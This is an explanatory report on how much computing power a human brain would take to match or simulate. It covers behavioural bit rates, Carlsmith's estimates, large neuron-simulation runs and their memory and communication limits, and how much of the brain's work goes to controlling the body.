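Far more information moves within the brain than comes out through behaviour. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. A skilled typist, for example, types 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

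They found similar rates in tasks that need little movement. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. Identifying one of its possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so the champion took in about 12 bits per second. Someone who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Across all their examples, from video games to reading, the rates range from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

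Zheng and Meister estimate that the 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times the rate of behaviour. Even a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister argue that photographic memory and the detail people seem to see at a glance, which doubters often cite, do not refute the figure. They say that memory champions do not exceed these rates and that the sense of detail is largely an illusion, since vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. They considered an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would have taken in only about 4 bits per second. They concede that a 1970 experiment implied 100 bits per second, but it had a single subject and they know of no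 study that confirmed it.

Another objection is that the brain may absorb a great deal unconsciously. Zheng and Meister respond with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The lines the kittens saw had orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning this takes only about two bits. The example shows how little information a general statistic contains, but not how much the brain stores about particular places, faces and events.

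The figure also depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate includes only differences that change the outcome of the task, so it counts which key a typist presses but not how hard. The typist's brain has to control the force of each finger and keep the body upright, but the rate excludes both. It also cannot be applied to activities with no clear right answer, such as dancing.

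A system with a low output rate can still need a lot of computing. Kimi K2.6, a language model with a trillion weights, needs about 3.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s to write at speaking speed. Zheng and Meister put spoken English at about 13 bits per second, so the model uses some 25 billion FLOPs for each bit. They divide the brain into an "outer" part, which handles the many signals from the senses and to the muscles, and an "inner" part, which works with the few bits that guide behaviour. They see good reasons for the outer part to have so many neurons, but say nobody has explained why the inner part needs so many. If it doesn't, a machine could do the same work with much less computing than an estimate based on every synapse suggests.

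### Carlsmith's verdict on the four methods

Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method more weight than the functional one. He doubts that the brain's abilities require more than the limit method's 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and suspects that even 10^20 would be more than enough. Based on this weighing, he thinks 10^15 is probably enough and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%.

He also gave separate probabilities for the narrower question of how much computing a model needs if it has a counterpart for every neuron and synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain.

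| FLOP/s needed | Probability | What would put the answer there |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% | Neurons fire less often than he assumed, or one FLOP covers several spikes |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | Simple neurons and about one FLOP per synaptic event |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | Learning and dendrites add up to a hundredfold |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | Neurons are as hard to imitate as the large networks suggest, or synapses need constant updating |
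| Above 10^21 | 5% | The arguments for a limit are wrong, or the brain's chemistry is very hard to reproduce with arithmetic |

The median is around 10^15 FLOP/s, and three-quarters of the probability lies below 10^17. Carlsmith thinks a model of this kind may do more computation than necessary, because groups of neurons often act together. One study he cites found that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons varied along only about ten dimensions. A program that tracked those ten quantities instead of simulating each cell would need far fewer FLOP/s.

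These are the judgements of one person, Carlsmith, in 2020. A philosopher by training, he calls them rough and subjective, and he warns that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample and probably leaned towards low estimates.

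## What it costs to simulate a whole human brain

Supercomputers can already simulate networks with as many neurons as a human brain, so researchers can measure the computing required instead of only estimating it. Two groups in China have each simulated 86 billion very simple neurons, and both found that memory and the traffic of spikes between processors limited the simulations far more than arithmetic did.

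### One step of a simulation

A simulation program divides time into steps of a millisecond or a tenth of a millisecond and spreads the neurons over thousands of processors. It repeats the same cycle for every step:

1. Each processor updates the voltage of every neuron it holds. If a voltage crosses the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage.
2. Each processor sends a list of the neurons that fired to the processors that hold their target cells.
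3. Each receiving processor looks up the synapses of those neurons and adds the synaptic weights to the inputs of the target cells.
4. When every processor has finished, the program moves on to the next step.

Both whole-brain models use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a kind of point neuron. The update is:

V_new = V + (Δt / C) × [g × (V_rest − V) + I]

V is the voltage, Δt the length of the step, C the membrane's capacitance, g the leak conductance and I the total current from synapses and background noise. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, gave every neuron four kinds of receptor, two excitatory and two inhibitory. For each kind, the program stores a number that increases by the synaptic weight when a spike arrives and then decays. These four numbers determine the synaptic current.

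By a rough count, updating one of these neurons takes 30 FLOP. With one-millisecond steps, 86 billion neurons need 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP for each second of brain activity. The model has 47.8 trillion synapses, and if each receives seven spikes per second, delivering them takes another 3.3 × 10^14 additions. The total is about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, three times the figure Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the whole brain.

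### The largest runs

In 2013 a Japanese and German team simulated a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on the K computer in Kobe. According to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), the machine took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity, and the network was about 1% the size of the brain's. That percentage assumes the brain has 10^15 synapses, and it would be about 4% with Sarpeshkar's estimate of 240 trillion. The team connected the neurons at random because it wanted to test the software and the machine rather than learn about the brain.

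In *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*, Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) reported a slightly larger final version of the K run, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. The synapses between excitatory neurons, about 64% of the total, changed strength with the timing of spikes, a form of learning that both later whole-brain runs left out.

Lu and colleagues (final version 2024) built their 86-billion-neuron model from brain scans of co-author Jianfeng Feng. They ran it on 14,012 GPUs, the graphics chips that also run most AI. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 firings per second and 118.8 seconds at 30.

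This model's published total of 47.8 trillion synapses probably counts each connection twice, because each one acts through two kinds of receptor. Cortical neurons receive 1,000 connections each and cerebellar neurons 100, which comes to about 23.9 trillion for the whole brain, half the published total.

In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated the cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, the successor to the K computer. The model has only 9 million neurons, but each consists of hundreds of compartments with their own voltages. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds. He said simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

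The largest run by number of synapses came in September 2026, when Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They used 18,432 nodes, or separate computers, of LineShine, the fastest supercomputer in the TOP500 ranking.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Speed | Slowdown against real time | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 processors | 11.3 petaflops peak | about 2,400 times | Realistic wiring, dendrites, most of the brain |
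| Human brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 126 petaflops peak | 65 to 119 times | Learning, signal delays, dendrites, most cortical synapses |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 7.31 petaflops sustained (estimate) | 32 times | Learning, neuromodulators, detailed sensory input, the rest of the brain |
| Human brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 24.44 petaflops sustained | not published | Learning, dendrites |

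The LineShine run took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues do not state how much brain activity it covered, so readers cannot calculate how much slower than real time it ran. The 24.44 petaflops is therefore the speed at which the machine worked, not the speed needed to run the simulated brain in real time. If the nodes drew their share of LineShine's 42.2 megawatts, a run of that length used about 28 megawatt-hours, enough to power a human brain for about 150 years.

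The mouse simulation took 32 seconds at 7.31 petaflops for each second of activity, which is 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. That is close to the 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s of Beniaguev's seven-layer network and far below the 10^13 that Carlsmith guessed for Hay's compartmental model. At the mouse figure, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Most of them are small granule cells, however, and the 21 billion neurons that Arkhipov's team assigns to the human cortex would need about 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

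### Why the processors wait

Each LineShine node has a peak speed of 120.6 teraflops, so 18,432 nodes could reach 2.22 exaflops. The simulation sustained 24.44 petaflops, or 1.1% of that peak. LineShine reaches about as low a percentage of its peak speed on the standard test that fetches a lot of scattered data.

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation run on a cluster with a peak speed of 126 petaflops. The model needs only about 3 petaflops to keep up with real time, so on arithmetic alone the cluster should run it some 40 times faster than a real brain, but it ran 65 times slower than one.

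A processor runs near its peak speed only when it can read long runs of neighbouring numbers and do several operations on each. Delivering a spike takes a single addition to a number that could be anywhere in memory. One GPU in the cluster has a peak speed of about 9 trillion FLOP/s. It reached about 54 billion FLOP/s, or 0.6% of its peak, when updating voltages, which are stored next to each other. When adding up incoming spikes, it reached 2 to 3 billion FLOP/s, or about 0.03%.

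Firing rates affect running time less than the synapse formula suggests. Raising the rate more than fourfold, from 7 to 30 spikes per second, made the run only 1.8 times longer. Most of the time went on work the program does in every step, whether or not neurons fire. If the trend also holds at lower rates, the same program would still take around 50 seconds to simulate one second of activity at the 0.1 to 1 spikes per second that Carlsmith considers realistic.

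Sending spikes between processors causes a different delay. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 target cells scattered at random over a machine with 100,000 cores, the independent units that make up a processor. Kunkel and colleagues point out that most cores will hold none of its targets and nearly all the rest will hold exactly one. Each spike then has to be sent to thousands of cores, nearly all of which do a single addition with it.

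Feng and colleagues measured this traffic on LineShine. They ran the program as 294,912 processes, each simulating about 290,000 neurons. The average process had to send spikes to about 19,000 others in 357-byte messages. The network's links approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so messages this small use about 4% of the capacity they take up.

They reduced the problem by sending messages through intermediate processes, which merge those heading in the same direction. They also used the time real spikes take to travel. In their model, a message has an average of 76 steps before its spikes are due, so the program sends urgent messages first and the others while the processors update neurons. In tests, this made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than the usual method, in which every process receives all the spikes and discards those it does not need.

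The approach works only while each node has enough computing to do while it waits for messages. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of nodes simulating half a brain from 2,304 to 9,216, the simulation ran at 93% of ideal efficiency. On 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71% because each node had too few neurons to keep it busy while the messages travelled. Adding processors therefore speeds up a brain simulation only up to a point.

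The brain's uneven wiring also slows the simulation. Lu and colleagues divided their model into 3-millimetre cubes of brain, called voxels, some of which have 35 times as many outgoing connections as others. All the GPUs must finish a step before any can start the next, and the slowest GPU took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long as the average in their tests. Placing strongly connected neurons on the same GPU cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to about half.

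They also simulated an artificial brain in which each voxel connects only to two neighbours. It ran considerably faster than a realistic model with as many neurons and synapses, so it is hard to compare runs by size alone. Another group later simulated 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses on part of the K computer. Each second of activity took 322 seconds to simulate, almost eight times faster than the 2013 network, which had half as many synapses. The connections between neurons depended on distance, which probably kept much of the communication local.

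### Storing the synapses

Memory determines how large a network can be. The program has to record each synapse's target cell, weight, type and signal delay. Kunkel and colleagues cut this record from 32 bytes to 16 for a synapse with a fixed weight, mostly by using shorter numbers, and needed 24 bytes for one whose weight changes with learning. These records took up less than half the memory. Much of the rest held tables for finding them, because each processor must be able to look up which of the billions of neurons on other processors have targets on it.

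The K run needed about 1 petabyte (10^15 bytes) of memory for 10.4 trillion synapses, or nearly 100 bytes each. Better data structures let the new software simulate five times as many neurons as the previous version on the same number of cores.

The cluster that Lu and colleagues used has 224 terabytes of GPU memory, less than five bytes for each of the model's 47.8 trillion synapses. Because memory and bandwidth were limited, they gave each cortical neuron only 1,000 connections. The count of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex works out to about 10,000 for each of the model's 16.33 billion cortical neurons. They estimate that simulating ten times as many synapses would take about nine times as much hardware, which comes to about 126,000 GPUs.

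Feng and colleagues avoided storing the synapses by recreating them when needed. Their model draws each synapse's target, weight and delay at random, within limits set by brain scans. A computer's random numbers come from a formula that always gives the same sequence from the same starting number, so the program can recreate a neuron's synapses each time it fires and then discard them. Together with a more compact index, this reduced memory use to 21.8% of what it was. The method requires more arithmetic, but the machine has arithmetic capacity to spare and is short of memory.

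The method works only if the synapses never change. If learning changed them, their weights would depend on the network's past activity, and the program would have to store every weight. At 100 bytes per synapse, as in the K run, 100 trillion synapses would take about 10 petabytes. LineShine's 18,432 nodes have 10.6 petabytes of memory, but only 1.2 petabytes is fast. A whole-brain model that learns might just fit, but the program would have to keep most of it in the slower memory.

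In 2013, Markus Diesmann, who led the K run, expected that exascale machines would be able to simulate the whole brain at the level of single neurons and synapses. LineShine has done so with 100 trillion synapses, near the low end of the usual range for the human brain, but without the learning that Diesmann's network included.

### What the simulated brains do

The neurons in both whole-brain models produce spikes, but neither model thinks, speaks or moves. Researchers compare the spike patterns with brain scans or with general features of real brain activity. Feng and colleagues simulated a resting brain in a healthy state and in epilepsy, and plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from each. Firing was steady in the healthy version and more irregular and clustered in the epileptic one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the output of simulations like theirs does not yet match fMRI, a type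 of scan that tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity.

Lu and colleagues compared their model with fMRI in more detail. They first adjusted the strength of its synapses until the simulated blood-oxygen signal followed the one from Feng's resting brain, with an average correlation of 0.93. Such an adjustment should produce a high correlation. The model has about 49.5 trillion parameters, while the resting scan has fewer than 10 million measurements (400 images of 23,863 voxels). To make the problem manageable, they assumed that the parameters of similar neurons in the same voxel come from one distribution, and estimated only that distribution. An average cortical voxel in the model contains about 830,000 neurons, so many different patterns of spikes could produce the same signal.

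In a second, harder test, Feng looked at pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant they were. Lu and colleagues worked out what input would reproduce the recorded signal in the primary visual cortex, fed it to that part of the model in place of the pictures, and let the activity spread. The correlation between the simulated and recorded signals was about 0.98 in the visual area, which they had fitted, but averaged 0.53 over the whole brain and 0.35 in the brainstem.

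The researchers also predicted Feng's ratings by applying a separate statistical formula, fitted to Feng's actual brain activity, to the simulated activity. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones. This suggests that wiring based on scans carries some information to roughly the right places, but it does not show that the model judged the pictures.

The mouse model represents individual cells more faithfully but has similar gaps. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025), it covers 86 connected regions and draws on the institute's databases of cell types and connections. Arkhipov warned that a model that runs is not necessarily complete or accurate. He thinks Fugaku could hold a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, but that making it realistic would take far more experimental data.

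Smaller models have begun to control simulated bodies. *Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model* describes a model of several mouse brain regions that ran on Fugaku and was connected to a simulated mouse on another computer. Researchers tested whether the model's commands could make the mouse's forelimb push and pull a lever.

### From worm to human

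Zanichelli and colleagues compare progress in simulating the brains of different animals and find that the obstacles change with brain size. Models of the worm *C. elegans* that follow its wiring and control a simulated body can reproduce some of its behaviours. Models of the whole fruit fly brain reproduce the known activity of certain circuits. A single GPU can simulate an entire nervous system of insect size, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle for either animal. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the connections between chips as the main hardware limits.

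A rough calculation shows that memory becomes the limit even for the mouse model. With Izhikevich's simple model, at 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the worm's 302 neurons need about 4 million FLOP/s. The mouse model's 9 million neurons need about 10^11 FLOP/s, a thousandth of one NVIDIA Rubin chip's peak speed with 32-bit numbers. But storing its 26 billion synapses at 16 bytes each would take more memory than one chip has. For a human brain with 100 trillion synapses, nine Rubin chips could do the arithmetic for the neurons, but storing the synapses would take about 5,600.

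The data needed to build such a model are scarcer than the machines to run it. To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring and recordings of its activity, preferably from the same individual. Datasets that include both from one individual are extremely rare. Optical methods can follow about a million neurons at once in the mouse cortex, but no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

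Mapping the wiring is also expensive. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original map of the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping the human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The price would probably be higher with today's methods, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes, and people still have to correct the computer's tracing by hand.

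## How much of the brain controls the body

The estimates so far cover the whole brain, including the tissue that keeps a person upright, moves the fingers and adjusts the heart rate. A computer that only thinks has no limbs or organs to run, so it should need less processing power than a whole brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses this argument to lower the estimate from 10^15 FLOP/s to between 10^13 and 10^14.

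Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, wants to forecast how many "digital minds" there will be by 2050. These are AI systems with traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence. One way to forecast their number is to divide the computing power available for them by the amount each one needs, so if each needs a tenth as much, the forecast is ten times as high. Shiller expects only a small share to be robots. Most would run on servers and have no muscles to control.

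A medical student made a similar argument about consciousness in an online post, *Correcting a misconception*. The student wrote that about 60 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum and plausibly do little more than filter noisy signals on their way to the limbs. The student also noted that leaving out those neurons removes two-thirds of the brain's cells but hardly changes the number of synapses.

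How much processing a machine could save also depends on what counts as running the body. In a narrow sense, it means movement, posture and the regulation of organs such as the heart and lungs. In a wide sense, it also includes processing input from the eyes, ears, skin and nose. Leaving out this sensory processing is harder to justify, because a machine that thinks still has to take in information. One of Shiller's own criteria for a digital mind is the ability to navigate a real or digital environment and interact with the things in it. The subtraction also assumes that thought is possible without a body, which some researchers doubt.

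### Mass, neurons and energy

When Azevedo and colleagues counted the brain's 86 billion neurons in 2009, they divided each brain into three parts before dissolving it. The parts were the cerebral cortex with its white matter (the bundles of axons that connect its regions), the cerebellum, and the rest of the brain. According to *All brains are made of this*, the rest consists of the brainstem, the diencephalon and the striatum. The brainstem controls breathing and heartbeat. The diencephalon includes the hypothalamus, which regulates temperature and hunger, and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. The striatum helps select actions.

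| Part of the brain | Mass | Neurons | Energy use (rough) | Synapses (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex and white matter | 1,233 g (82%) | 16.3 billion (19%) | 65% to 82% | 164 trillion (93%) |
| Cerebellum | 154 g (10%) | 69.0 billion (80%) | 10% to 27% | 6 trillion (3%) |
| Everything else | 118 g (8%) | 0.7 billion (1%) | 8% | 7 trillion (4%) |

If the cerebellum only controls movement, then controlling the body takes up 80% of the brain's neurons but 10% of its mass. The figures differ so much because the cerebellum's neurons are tiny and tightly packed. Lu and colleagues estimate that an average 3-millimetre cube of cerebellum contains 42.5 million neurons, compared with 0.83 million for the same volume of cortex.

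Organ regulation takes up little of the brain. The regions in the bottom row of the table contain only 1% of the brain's neurons and 8% of its mass, and two of them, the thalamus and the striatum, also take part in thinking.

The neuron counts are less certain than they appear in the table. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the cortex, whose averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Within each study, some people had at least twice as many as others. Goriely's doubts about the total of 86 billion also apply to the figures for the three parts, because they come from the same four brains. But even at 21 billion, the cortex would have fewer than a third as many neurons as the cerebellum.

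Energy use gives a figure between those for mass and neurons. Researchers have used radioactive tracers in animals and people to measure how much glucose each part of the brain uses. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* divides these amounts by the number of neurons in each part. On average, a neuron in the cortex uses at least ten times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. If the ratio were exactly ten, and the rest of the brain used energy in proportion to its mass, the cerebellum would use about 27% of the brain's energy. If every gram of brain used the same amount, the cerebellum would use 10%, and a cortical neuron would use 34 times as much as a cerebellar one. Since the brain uses 20 watts, these shares put the cerebellum between 2 and 5.5 watts.

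The cortex also has areas for movement and for each of the senses. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) assigns about 27% of the human cortex to vision, 8% to hearing and 2% to 3% to smell. Maps of the cortex commonly assign about 7% each to movement and touch. Controlling the body takes up about 7% of the cortex if it means only movement, or about 52% if it also includes these four senses, counting smell as 3%.

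These shares are rough, and the one for vision is the least certain. Elsewhere, *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* puts it at 30%, with a plausible range of 15% to 40%. The boundary between sensing and thinking is also partly a matter of choice, since areas that recognise faces or read words could count as either.

*Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) divided the cortex very differently. It credited neural networks with roughly human performance at the work of 70% of the cortex and described only four areas at the front, about 20% of the cortex, as still out of reach. Counting only those four areas as thought would leave much more of the brain out of the comparison. But the division reflects a 2016 judgement of what software could do, not what the tissue is for, and the excluded areas include some that handle language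 and memory.

### The cerebellum's synapses

For estimates based on the synapse formula, the cerebellum's share of synapses matters more than its share of neurons. Two cell types account for most of the cerebellum's synapses.

The granule cells receive about five synapses each, which for 69 billion cells makes 0.35 trillion synapses. The other type is the Purkinje cell, which carries the output of the cerebellar cortex. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* gives a count of about 15 million Purkinje cells with 10,000 to 100,000 synapses each, and AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* lists a maximum of 200,000. The calculation is:

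15 million cells × 100,000 synapses = 1.5 trillion synapses

At 200,000 synapses per cell, the total is 3 trillion synapses, and at 10,000 it is 0.15 trillion. Adding the granule cells' synapses gives a total of between 0.5 and 3.4 trillion for the cerebellum.

The table uses Lu and colleagues' higher average of 85 synapses per neuron in the cerebellum, which comes to 5.9 trillion. It also assumes 10,000 synapses for each neuron outside the cortex and cerebellum, which is probably generous. Adding the 164 trillion in the neocortex gives about 177 trillion synapses in the whole brain, with 3% of them in the cerebellum. If the cerebellum had 3.4 trillion synapses instead, its share would be 2%.

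The usual method of counting neurons misses almost all Purkinje cells. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* lists them among the few types of neuron that lack the marker protein the method relies on. This barely affects the neuron count, since the cerebellum has 15 million Purkinje cells and 69 billion neurons in total. But Purkinje cells probably receive most of the cerebellum's synapses.

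Simulations on the K computer illustrate how much the number of synapses matters. According to Lu and colleagues, a program called MONET used the whole machine to simulate a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. The simulation had 39 times as many neurons as the random network of 2013 but, at 85 synapses per neuron, only about half as many synapses. The programs were different, so the comparison is loose.

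The cerebellum might do a larger share of the brain's computing than its 3% of the synapses suggests, if its granule cells fire more often than cortical neurons. It would handle 10% of the brain's synaptic events if its synapses received spikes about three times as often as the average synapse. That is possible, particularly while a person is moving.

The computing power needed also depends on the type of computer. In *thoughts on hardware compute requirements for agi*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that graphics chips are fast only when they multiply full tables of numbers. In a simulated brain region, most entries in such a table are zero because most pairs of neurons are not connected. The commenter estimates that this raises the computing power needed to run a brain model on these chips from 10^14 to about 10^17 FLOP/s, and says the cerebellum is the worst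 case because its connections are the sparsest. A program that stores only the existing connections avoids the wasted multiplications, but memory then slows it down.

Simplifying a model can also change the shares. Lu and colleagues cut the connections of cortical neurons to about a tenth of the real number but did not cut those of cerebellar neurons, so the cerebellum has about 29% of the connections in their simulated brain.

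### Whether the cerebellum and motor cortex only control movement

People with damage to the cerebellum walk unsteadily, misjudge distances when reaching and slur their speech, and for a long time most neuroscientists regarded it as an organ of movement. Its tissue looks the same throughout under a microscope, so researchers work out what each part does from the regions of the cortex it communicates with.

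In 2011 Randy Buckner and colleagues mapped these links with fMRI scans of 1,000 people at rest. Activity in any part of the brain rises and falls over several seconds, and parts that work together tend to rise and fall together. For each point in the cerebellum, the team found the cortical network whose activity matched it most closely. They made the map from 500 people and got the same layout from the other 500.

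Buckner's team concluded that most of the human cerebellum maps to association areas, the parts of the cortex that combine information instead of handling a single sense or moving muscles. *Cerebellar Contributions to Major Depression* summarises the result more cautiously, saying that about half of the cerebellar cortex has higher cognitive and emotional functions. These regions are mostly towards the back of the cerebellum. The amount of cerebellum linked to each cortical network was roughly proportional to the network's size in the cortex, although the primary visual cortex had no counterpart in the cerebellum.

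*Resting state cortico-cerebellar functional connectivity networks* explains that the method assigns each point to the single network that matches it best, so the map doesn't show when a point works with several networks. Correlated activity also doesn't show what the cerebellum computes or whether a person could think without it.

Later studies using other methods found the same pattern. *The detailed organization of the human cerebellum* maps the cerebellum in individual people instead of averaging over a group, and reports separate zones linked to networks for remembering, language and working out what others think. In *Functional Connectivity of the Cognitive Cerebellum*, Habas (2021) reviewed scans, anatomical tracing and studies of patients, and concluded that the newer part of the cerebellum takes part in all the major networks of the cortex, above all the one for planning and control.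 This newer part expanded during evolution along with the front of the cortex.

Counting the motor cortex, the cerebellum and everything else outside the cortex as controlling the body gives the body 82% of the brain's neurons. If half of the cerebellum serves thought, that share falls to 42%. The body's share of the synapses falls only from 14% to 12%, because the cerebellum has so few.

The motor cortex also does more than drive muscles. Textbooks show it as a strip with a continuous map of the body, running from the foot at the top, through the hand, to the mouth. Gordon and colleagues (2023) scanned people in much greater detail and found that three other regions interrupt the map on each side of the brain. These regions don't move any particular body part. They become active when a person plans or coordinates actions, and they connect to a network that controls goals and to circuits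 that adjust the body's state, such as its arousal. Planning and control of the organs therefore overlap in the same tissue, so subtraction can't cleanly separate them. But the motor areas make up only about 7% of the cortex, so reassigning part of them would barely change the total.

Sensory areas can also take on other work. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex responds to Braille and spoken language. The visual cortex of sighted people may not do this, but the finding suggests that what a cortical area does depends heavily on the signals it receives. The 2016 review similarly argued that all of the cortex has much the same structure and probably works on the same principles.

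The estimate could perhaps leave out the whole cerebellum, even the half that takes part in thought. One theory is that the cerebellum makes up for slow nerve signals by learning to predict what the cortex is about to need. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a nerve, so if the theory is right, a machine might not need such a predictor.

### People born without a cerebellum

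A few people have been born without a cerebellum and have lived to adulthood. A commenter on *Correcting a misconception* describes a woman whose condition went unnoticed until she had a brain scan as an adult. She could not speak intelligibly or walk unassisted until she was about seven, and her coordination was poor, but she otherwise behaved like most people. In other reported cases, people had lasting difficulties with language, planning or emotion as well as movement.

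These cases are better evidence of how much computing is enough than of what the cerebellum does. If one person can hold a conversation, work and raise a family with about 17 billion neurons, then a machine equivalent to those neurons could do the same, even if the cerebellum helps other people do these things. If computing is proportional to the number of neurons, which is the most favourable assumption for this argument, the estimate falls from 10^15 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If it is proportional to the number of synapses, the missing cerebellum would have accounted for only 3% of the computing.

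The rest of the brain probably compensated during childhood, and it can also compensate for missing regions that have nothing to do with the body. A footnote in *The Cerebellum Beyond Motor Control* mentions a woman known as EG, who is highly intelligent despite missing an entire lobe of her brain, and notes that she might have been even more intelligent with it. Her case and the missing cerebellums both suggest that the brain has more tissue than an ordinary mental life requires, but they do not show that the extra tissue is there to control the body.

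### Brain size and body size

Another way to estimate the body's share is to compare species, since large animals tend to have large brains whether or not they are clever. In 1973 the psychologist Harry Jerison fitted a curve to the brain and body masses of many mammals. In grams, it is:

expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3)

Surface area also grows as the two-thirds power of mass, so the exponent would make sense if the brain needed tissue in proportion to the skin and muscle it deals with. An animal's encephalisation quotient is its actual brain mass divided by the mass expected from the formula. For a 65-kilogram person the formula gives 194 grams. The average brain in the study by Azevedo and colleagues weighed 1,509 grams, which makes the quotient about 7.8. Chimpanzees score between 2.2 and 2.5.

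Jerison thought of the neurons beyond the expected number as "extra" neurons available for intelligence. By this reasoning, a mammal of human size needs 194 of the 1,509 grams, or 13%, to function, and the other 87% is extra. The 13% is close to the narrow share by synapses, but the two measure different things, because a mammal's expected brain already covers seeing, hearing, remembering and learning, and the extra tissue in humans includes a large visual cortex.

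The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who developed the method of counting neurons in dissolved tissue, objects to the quotient partly because it assumes that brains of equal mass are equally powerful. Such brains can contain very different numbers of neurons. As rodent species evolve larger brains, their neurons become larger and more spread out, whereas primate neurons stay densely packed. Neurons are also more spread out in some large carnivores. In the study of dogs and other carnivores, a brown bear had about as many neurons in its cortex as a cat, although the bear's brain is roughly ten times larger.

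She also points out that the quotient is a poor guide to cognitive ability. Capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas, but gorillas do better on tests of cognition. The human quotient looks exceptional partly because people compare themselves with great apes, which have unusually small brains for their bodies. Humans have about as many neurons as expected for a primate with their brain mass.

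Her work also casts doubt on the idea that a bigger body needs many more neurons to run it. Watson, Provis and Herculano-Houzel (2012) counted the nerve cells that move the face in marsupials and primates, and found that their number grows only slowly with body mass. If the same holds for the rest of the body, large animals have heavier brains mainly because their neurons are bigger, and the human body may need less of the brain than Jerison's 13%.

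The African elephant is a good test of whether counting neurons can estimate a brain's computing power. Its brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human's, but 251 billion are in the cerebellum and fewer than 6 billion in the cortex. If a human brain needed 10^15 FLOP/s and computing were proportional to total neurons, an elephant's brain would need 3 × 10^15. If computing were proportional to cortical neurons, it would need about a third of the human figure. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* prefers cortical neurons because ranking species by them matches most people's impression of which animals are clever. That is a weak standard because those impressions favour animals that resemble humans.

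Researchers have suggested that the elephant needs such a large cerebellum to control its trunk, which can pick a single leaf or lift a log. If so, tens of billions of neurons can serve one part of the body, which supports the argument for subtracting the cerebellum. But the elephant is unusual, with about 45 cerebellar neurons for every cortical one, compared with about four in humans. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the cortex has between 12% and 25% of the brain's neurons in most mammals, and the human figure of 19% is in the middle of that range. The human cerebellum is therefore about as large as one would expect from the size of the cortex, which is easier to explain if the two work together than if the cerebellum only serves the limbs.

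### Subtracting the body from the estimate

The table shows what remains of 10^15 FLOP/s after subtracting the body's share by each measure. In the narrow sense, that share covers the motor cortex, the cerebellum and everything outside the cortex, and the wide sense adds the sensory areas. Two columns count only half of the cerebellum as serving the body. Figures are in units of 10^14 FLOP/s, so the starting point is 10.

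| Measure | Narrow, whole cerebellum | Narrow, half of cerebellum | Wide, whole cerebellum | Wide, half of cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.8 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Energy (high figure for the cerebellum) | 6.0 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
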